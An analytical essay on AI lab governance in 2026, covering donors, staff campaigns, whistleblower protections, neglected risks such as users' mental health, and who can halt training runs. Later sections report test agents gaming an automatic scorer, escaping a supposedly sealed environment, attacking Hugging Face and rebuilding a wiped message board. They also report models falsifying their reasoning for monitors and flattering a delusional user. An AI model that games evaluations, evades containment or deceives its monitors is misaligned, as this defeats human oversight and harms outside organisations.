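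Some of the new funding channels rely on long-standing donors. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had argued the Singularity Institute's side in a long exchange with Karnofsky in 2011. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares. These evaluators disagree with Coefficient on many points, and Tallinn wants to fund speed limits and off-switches for AI, but they have all been arguing with one another for years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

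Much larger sums may come from shareholders in the labs. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. A tenth of that each year would be $37 billion, though only part would go to AI safety, and the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* predicts that these donors will turn to a few advisers close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient and Longview. Berger told Smith that his organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

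When Coefficient invests in an AI company, by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to study. Its donors still have such an interest. TNW points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for scrutinizing the labs would shrink just when scrutiny was most needed. If the shares rose, more of the people who check Anthropic's models would owe their salaries to Anthropic's success, and they might become as careful about offending its shareholders as Cremer and Kemp's colleagues were about offending Open Philanthropy.

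## Staff against executives: the campaigns of 2026

In 2026, many AI lab employees criticized their labs bluntly, even though their salaries and shares depended on the companies. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that their employers' technology might kill everyone, and OpenAI employees pledged money to a political group opposed to the one their president had funded. If staff can make executives change course, founders have less control over safety priorities than their votes and titles suggest.

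### What dissenters could do before 2026

An employee who disagreed with a lab's leaders could resign, sign an open letter or leak documents to a journalist. Open letters had sometimes worked. Google adopted its pledge on weapons after staff protests in 2018, and OpenAI's employees got Altman back as chief executive in 2023. But their letter helped him defeat the board that was supposed to oversee him, so staff pressure doesn't always make a lab more cautious.

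Resigning is a weak protest if the person who leaves can't explain why. The non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024 also forbade departing employees to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman denied knowing about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. He may not have read them closely, but he can hardly blame anyone else for the policy.

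OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them within about a week of the first article. That July, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some people leaving his company had signed non-disparagement terms too, and said they were free to raise concerns about safety.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who were still at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people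 who report crimes, and that many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### What the law protects now

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or from using contracts to prevent such reports. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

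The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may fall outside it. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect someone who posts on social media, talks to a journalist, or goes to the kind of independent organization that the 2024 signatories had in mind.

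Employees can also report breaches of the law itself, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Staff can therefore use the law to hold leaders to their promises, but leaders still decide what to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, so an employee who thinks the company should pause has since had no broken commitment to report. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act were due to gain protection under the general whistleblower directive in August 2026.

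### A letter that the executives signed too

The largest staff campaign of the year, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), began on 28 July. Its signatories, eventually 1,171 by the organizers' count, wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress.

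The workers in the campaign did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of them and said they wanted only the option to pause later. Nolan connects the campaign to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier.

Amodei signed the statement, along with several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it was hardly a revolt. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

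Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." The objection has some force against Amodei, who could at least have slowed his own company down and did so a little four months later, but none against a research engineer, who can't stop anything. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another lab, signed but added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

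Schulman also gave the best reason to think the campaign mattered. He wrote that it helped establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. An employee who privately thinks the race is reckless may keep quiet for fear of being the only one. After July, that employee could look up more than a thousand colleagues and rivals, perhaps including their own chief scientist, who had said something similar under their own names.

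The signatures achieved little at Meta. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself and of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such machines.

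Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one.

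Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment, although the company had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. Amodei then replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a post by the blogger paddo that quotes this reply, concludes that the two men agreed about the facts but disagreed about what follows from them. Coxon left the industry, while Amodei published his proposal for pacing AI and kept building the technology.

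Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually do so. He is a good witness to what insiders believe, and Hubinger backed him up on that, but he offered no evidence of a particular lapse at Anthropic.

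The resignation probably did not produce Amodei's proposal. Amodei had been asking for stronger rules since June, and he gave faster progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. Coxon may have affected the timing, and he certainly affected how many people were paying attention. By paddo's count, his posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's had when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic could easily replace a researcher who had been there since spring, but the public's knowledge of its staff's opinions was harder to ignore.

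### Brockman's second $25 million

Staff are more likely to have changed a decision in the case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. In 2025, he and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates for Congress who favour the AI industry. A super PAC is an American political group that may spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

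Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced in a memo to staff that the company would not fund super PACs itself, and he told CNN that it wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). Anthropic had just announced $20 million for a group that campaigned for more regulation. But OpenAI did not control the private donation made by Brockman, one of its founders. Many OpenAI employees saw that donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, and they questioned Lehane about it at a meeting in May.

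On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the company's politics, according to internal messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, OpenAI stated that Brockman's support was personal, that the company did not direct the super PAC or have any view into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for it.

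Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt terrible about how distracting the super PAC had become and had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that Brockman never announced this publicly, and the New York Times revealed it only on 30 September. In July, apparently unsatisfied, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, describe the donations as a sign of division inside the company. They can also be a sign of health, since employees who fear for their jobs don't usually fund their president's political opponents.

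Brockman's message is strong evidence that the staff mattered, although he was writing to people who wanted to hear that. But his money was already late before the May meeting. In February the super PAC had told the Times to expect it by the end of March, and it didn't come. Either staff had complained to him earlier or he had doubts of his own. He said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, which seems about right.

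Leading the Future could operate without his money because it had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The employees changed what their president did with his money, but they probably had little effect on the election.

### OpenAI and the state bills

OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Musk supported. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's posts, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The bills dealt with independent organizations to assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, protection of children who use companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. He also listed earlier support for laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts.

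In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI this way. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company in Washington, though a White House official called it an incredible partner. The complaint gives the employees' account some support, because the source had no wish to flatter them.

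OpenAI says otherwise. A spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but told Curi that the pace of the company's own technological advances ultimately drove policy. Lehane similarly wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the bills because of the recent jump in capabilities. People close to the companies described a third motive, saying that executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and preferred to influence its content.

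All these explanations predict the same endorsements, so the endorsements don't show which is right. The timing suggests that OpenAI gave up little. All four California bills had already passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them and needed only the governor's signature. A company that expects to lose can endorse a bill at that stage and get credit for it. Still, OpenAI could have asked the governor for a veto instead.

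### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), the case involved work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they allegedly shared confidential information with such an organization. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* adds that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

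OpenAI didn't name them, but the Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all recently posted about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak, who lost his job within three weeks, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

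The dismissals may have had nothing to do with these opinions. A company whose models have broken into other people's systems has unusually good reasons to guard its secrets, and criticizing safety in public doesn't give an employee the right to share confidential material. But only OpenAI has seen the evidence, and it has an interest in the dismissals appearing justified. To judge them, an outsider would need to know what the three employees shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed less critical employees for similar breaches.

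SB 53 would probably not help them even if they had been warning of a real danger, because a private evaluator isn't among the recipients the law lists. OpenAI's true motive may matter less to their former colleagues than the uncertainty about it. Someone who can't tell whether the dismissals were for leaking or for complaining has a reason to avoid both, or at least to complain less to outsiders who know enough to check the complaint.

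### The models that staff did not want released

By November the disagreement had extended to whether the labs should release their strongest models or train new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been hard or even impossible to contain in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives were out of touch with the danger, and people who knew the models well feared that leaders would choose profit over safety.

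OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even against its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

A model can cause harm without being released, as when an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If labs kept their best systems for themselves, strangers couldn't misuse them, but fewer outsiders could examine them and the companies would have tools that nobody else had. Employees who want fewer releases could therefore increase the power of the executives they distrust.

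The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show what "many" of several thousand think. But six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The staff may have influenced the decision, or the same test results may have alarmed both them and their managers. Amodei had given similar reasons for caution since September, so the second explanation needs fewer assumptions.

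### Why executives listen to researchers

The usual explanation for researchers' influence is that few people can improve the most capable models. Curi reports that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An unhappy researcher can move to another lab within weeks, taking years of experience along. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people, a telling admission because investors generally dislike regulation.

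An executive who thinks only about costs should give way when the expected loss from departures exceeds the price of the concession:

n × q × c > K

Here n is the number of researchers who object, q is how much likelier each is to leave if the executive refuses, c is the cost of losing one, and K is the price of giving in. Suppose that 20 researchers object, that a refusal makes each 10 percentage points likelier to leave, and that losing one costs $50 million. The expected loss is then $100 million. That is far more than enough to make a president drop a $25 million donation, especially as he keeps the money. If a long halt in training would cost the company $5 billion, the same threat is worth only a fiftieth of what the staff would need. A hundred researchers would have to be certain to leave, or a thousand would have to be 10 points likelier to. These figures are invented, but the pattern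 resembles what happened in 2026:

| What staff asked for | What leaders did | Other reasons leaders had |
|---|---|---|
| No more money for Leading the Future | Brockman dropped the second $25 million | Criticism from outside, and his own doubts |
| Support for state regulation | OpenAI endorsed bills it had not backed before | Stronger models, and a belief that rules were coming anyway |
| A government effort to make a slowdown possible | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it | It required nothing of them at once |
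| Firm limits on military use of Gemini | Google signed without them | Pressure from the government and competition |
| An end to training stronger models | Short pauses and delays | Security incidents and test results |

Staff got most of what they wanted where executives could grant it easily. But their threat to leave for a rival only works if they have somewhere better to go. A researcher who dislikes OpenAI's politics can join Anthropic, as Leike did when he lost faith in OpenAI's commitment to safety. One who thinks all the labs are going too fast gains nothing by moving between them, and helps the new employer go faster. Coxon drew that conclusion and left the field. The threat therefore works best against problems specific to one company, and poorly against the race between labs, which most of the 2026 campaigns were about.

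Researchers may not stay scarce either. Nolan reports that in June Anthropic said its Claude models were already writing most of the code going into its products and systems. If AI takes over more of the research, as the July signatories expected, labs will need fewer of the researchers they now fear losing. Researchers would then lose their influence at about the time they say the danger is greatest.

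### Who has no such influence

Most people who work for AI companies are easier to replace. Google dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel. Occupying an office is more disruptive than posting on X, so the cases aren't equivalent, but few of those employees had rival labs competing to hire them. Contractors have even less leverage. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm. They knew more than most executives about what that work did to people, but SB 53 protects only employees.

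The public has even less say inside the labs than staff do. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI, or who have already found fake pictures of themselves online, can't threaten to resign as employees can. But they can press politicians, and Senator Bernie Sanders answered Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development.

This affects which dangers staff campaigns raise. The July signatories wrote about automated research and loss of control, which had worried Amodei and Altman for years. Hubinger, who did most to confirm Coxon's warning, had developed his best-known idea with MIRI's support. People like these joined labs whose founders shared their fears, so they are well placed to notice when an executive neglects a danger they all believe in, but less likely to notice a danger none of them thinks about. One exception is Laura Weidinger, who led DeepMind's 2021 catalogue of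 harms from language models. She also signed in July, and her comment was about whether the technology would serve the public interest.

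## Which risks were missed, and what corrected the mistakes

Each of the seven organizations below missed or misjudged a risk that later turned out to matter. The last column lists what did most to correct each mistake.

| Organization | Who held control | Leaders' stated view of risk | Priority that followed | Neglected danger | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit board on paper, Altman in practice | Extinction, and AGI under one person's control | Releasing AI widely, step by step | Harm to users' mental health, and agents escaping from tests | Lawsuits and accidents |
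| Anthropic | Its founders, with a board that a trust helps elect | Loss of control, and authoritarian states getting there first | Frontier models with tested safeguards | Cyberattacks, never a formal category in its framework | The abilities of its own model |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Loss of control and misuse | Research on controlling AI | Military use without binding limits | Nothing so far |
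| xAI | Musk | Extinction, and AI that doesn't seek the truth | A chatbot with few filters | Sexualized images of real people | Regulators and public anger |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Talk of doom is irresponsible | Open models and engaging chatbots | Children's conversations with chatbots | Journalists, senators and lawsuits |
| MIRI | Yudkowsky, and colleagues who accepted his argument | Extinction, very probably | Mathematics about ideal agents | AI built from neural networks | The failure of its own research, and ChatGPT |
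| Open Philanthropy | Moskovitz and Tuna, on Karnofsky's advice | Doubtful about AI safety work at first, later convinced | Grants for AI safety from 2015 | AI safety itself, until then | A prediction of Karnofsky's that failed |

The last column lists no boards or trusts, although they exist to catch such mistakes. OpenAI's directors tried to correct their chief executive but failed. MIRI and Open Philanthropy are the only two organizations whose leaders changed course mainly because they admitted that one of their beliefs had proved wrong. Neither had a product to defend, which presumably made the admission easier.

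A table like this can include only neglect that somebody eventually noticed. Finding out what the labs leave out as a group requires counting what they work on.

### What the labs study and what they leave out

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation or copyright. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, and left research on bias to the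 universities.

Strauss and colleagues offer a commercial explanation. A company that studies how its product hurts people may produce evidence for plaintiffs and regulators, so it has a reason not to do the research or not to publish it. But universities have no chatbot to protect, and their figure was hardly better, at 6%. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't see how people use the models. That explains the lack of research on addiction well, but it is a weaker explanation for medical errors, which anybody with an account can test. Part of the gap probably comes from what AI researchers in general find interesting. The companies' figure also leaves out their private research, and because it pools all five companies, it can't show whether any leader did better than the rest.

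Headcounts are a cruder measure. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working on AI safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The total depends on what counts as safety work. Anthropic's roughly 60 research teams on threats, safeguards and economic effects would reach 373 by themselves if they averaged six or seven people. But the count included about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Definitions and company size can't easily explain a gap that large, and it is consistent with what former staff have said about Musk's dislike of safety restrictions.

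*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies' written safety policies against a strict standard borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. They start from a list of known dangers, typically weapons and cyberattacks, and test for those. If the leaders who approved the list never thought of a danger, the tests are unlikely to reveal it.

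*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans, representative by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with interviews of the 100 people Time magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation and saw many more benefits. The academics and non-billionaires among them held views closer to the public's.

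Moreira and colleagues suggest that talk of regulation deflects attention from making money, but interviews can't establish a motive. The comparison is also loose, because Time's journalists had asked each person about their own work, and the list includes artists and officials. Even so, it counts against the charge that only a few founders are preoccupied with losing control of AI. The larger disagreement seems to be about the benefits, and someone who expects great benefits will accept more risk.

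### Users' mental health

Harm to users' mental health is a good candidate for a missed risk, because warnings about it are much older than the labs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described a simple program that imitated a therapist. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and ten years later he wrote that even brief contact with it could cause delusional thinking in normal people. DeepMind's 2021 catalogue of harms included the danger that users would trust a chatbot too much because it seemed human. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and his widow blamed it. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son.

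The companies did not revise their frameworks in response. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked a related risk, how persuasive its models were, but the company dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. That same month it released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and it had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery before release, and its other results looked good, so it released the update.

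That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* quotes an exchange in which a simulated user had stopped taking psychiatric medication and believed that streetlights went out when they walked under them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied that it was honoured to witness the discovery.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks later. In October it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The company reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in such conversations 65% to 80% less often, and it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future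 models. Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations, and California passed a law requiring companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for suicidal users.

The 1.2 million is not a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed, since roughly one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, and many would talk about it to whoever or whatever was available. But OpenAI could have made such an estimate much earlier. The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the change. The flattery episode had already embarrassed the company and led it to promise better tests, and the lawsuits probably made that vague plan urgent.

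Most safety frameworks still treat the subject as an ordinary product problem. California's law on frontier AI counts only single large incidents as catastrophes, so deaths that happen one at a time in separate homes do not qualify, however many there are.

The companies that neglected this harm all had products that do better when people keep coming back to them. A preoccupation with extinction cannot explain the neglect at Meta, whose leader dismissed talk of extinction. Strauss and colleagues note that Meta loosened its rules on romantic role-play after the suits against Character.AI had begun.

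### When leaving something out is reasonable

Every organization has to leave most dangers to others. If a lab split 200 safety researchers evenly among 100 dangers, each danger would get two people, and the lab would probably solve none of them. Not working on a danger is a mistake only if the leaders could have known at the time that moving some effort to it would prevent more harm than it allowed, and if nobody else was better placed to do the work.

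By this standard, Hassabis can reasonably leave the distribution of wealth to governments, which have the power to tax. OpenAI could not reasonably leave mental health to others, because only it could read the conversations on a large scale and change the model. Testing the model for flattery would also have cost a tiny part of its budget. OpenAI's progress between August and October 2025 suggests that the problem was not especially hard once the company made it a priority.

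### Five labs, one and a half opinions

One lab's oversight would matter less if the other labs made different mistakes. But the labs' judgments are probably correlated, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how much this costs. Suppose that n labs each estimate how serious a danger is, that their errors are about equally large, and that the errors of any two labs have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

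n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five labs whose errors correlate at 0.6, this gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent opinions. The 0.6 is illustrative, and the true correlation might be much lower or higher. At 0.2, the five labs would count as about 2.8 independent opinions.

Adding more labs of the same kind hardly helps. If the labs' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten labs are worth about 1.6 independent opinions, and the total cannot exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, however many labs are added. An outsider who is just as accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, adds one full independent opinion, provided that people give the outsider's view enough weight. A regulator or a psychiatrist may therefore contribute more than five new companies founded by alumni of the old ones.

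The labs' common origins and their habit of watching one another are both reasons to expect a high correlation. The raters of the twelve frameworks found that several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If they all do this, their standards can fall together without anyone breaking a rule. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could spread a good test quickly, but it could also make all three miss the same danger unless it gives real power to people from outside the labs.

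### Who can correct a leader

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions from the political scientist Mark Bovens for correcting a powerful leader: the overseer must be able to see what the leader does, demand a justification and impose a consequence. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medical devices as strong because the agency reviews products before sale, holds public hearings and can order recalls. He considers the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest design of the six arrangements he compares. The ratings are one person's judgment, but the conditions are useful for comparing who or what corrected the mistakes in these cases.

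| Corrector | What they see | What they can do | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards | Mostly what the chief executive tells them | Dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI's did, for five days |
| Anthropic's trust | Company briefings and risk reports | Elect directors, request outside reviews | No known clash with the founders |
| Owners | Results, and whatever they ask for | Replace leaders and change terms | Google acted when products fell behind |
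| Staff | Nearly everything | Leave, or speak out | Won mostly cheap concessions |
| Courts | Private documents and sworn testimony, years later | Award damages, order changes | Exposed a great deal, mostly after the harm |
| Regulators | What the law makes companies report | Fine companies or block products | Acted on Grok's images within weeks |

The people who know most about a problem usually have little power to correct it. Staff notice problems early but can only threaten to leave. Judges can impose real penalties, but they rule long after the event. Boards should have both the knowledge and the power to act, but they get their information from the person they are supposed to check.

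Owners are the least likely to correct safety mistakes. They have strong reason to intervene when a model is late, but much less when it endangers strangers. Courts have been useful even apart from their verdicts, because they can force people to hand over documents. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but it made the founders' private emails and the directors' sworn testimony public. No regulator has obtained and published anything comparable.

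### The break-in at Hugging Face and the two pauses

Accidents have corrected the labs faster than any of these people have. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, in an environment it believed was sealed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face in the process. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

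*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Engineers at OpenAI had seen some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted its tests, the agents built another within days.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had got into real organizations' systems without permission. On one day in August, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic had worried about loss of control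 for about a decade and ranked it among their top concerns, but they still missed it while it was happening on their own computers, which shows that leaders can make a risk a priority without getting anyone to check the logs for it.

OpenAI paused twice in the following weeks. In August it stopped its largest reinforcement learning run after cybersecurity researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that some business customers lost access mid-task. By mid-September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described concerns that the model's misbehaviour was becoming harder to monitor.

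The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These were real corrections. The August pause is more encouraging because it followed a rating under a rule OpenAI had written beforehand, whereas the September correction came after a model had already got out. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Learning from accidents also works only while the accidents are small enough to survive, as Yudkowsky has said for twenty years. The UN panel similarly concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance about more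 capable systems.

### A public list of who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a first step that needs neither a law nor an agreement between rivals. Every lab would publish who can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already working, and who is responsible for the decision if it goes ahead. A proper answer would name a person, give the date the arrangement began and a number that others can check, and describe a stop that the lab has used or tested in front of independent observers. A lab that has never stopped anything should say so. Publishing this wouldn't reveal a model's abilities or require anyone to slow down, so one lab could go first with little disadvantage. Contracts and laws that give outsiders the power to stop a decision would come later.

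A list of who makes each safety decision might have helped in May 2026, when engineers saw the strange traffic and nobody treated it as a reason to halt. Alex Turner, who spent weeks seeking binding limits on Google's Pentagon deal, would also have known from it whose decision that was. For xAI and Meta, the list would probably show that one person at each company has the final say, which is worth publishing but would not correct any mistakes.

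A list can also be wrong about who holds power. In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI would have listed its board as the body able to dismiss the chief executive. The board had the legal authority to do so, but in practice it couldn't make the dismissal last. Requiring a test works well for machinery, but a board can't rehearse a dismissal to find out whether the staff would leave with the chief executive.

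Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning whether people can stop a system, from institutional control, meaning whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds concerns technical control. To judge institutional control, outsiders need to know who may give the order and whether that person's pay depends on the run continuing. Anthropic has partly addressed this with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, though they will only be able to verify and report, not stop anything.

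Naming a person could make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to judge a decision by how the person handled the evidence and the warnings, whatever the outcome. They also concede that a record achieves little unless somebody can impose consequences. Rost doubts disclosure because models can now recognize tests and behave differently in them. That is a serious objection to relying on published test results, but it hardly affects a list of people. The proposal is modest and seems worth adopting, chiefly because a lab that can't fill in the names would find this out before an accident.

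### What one person's judgment is good for

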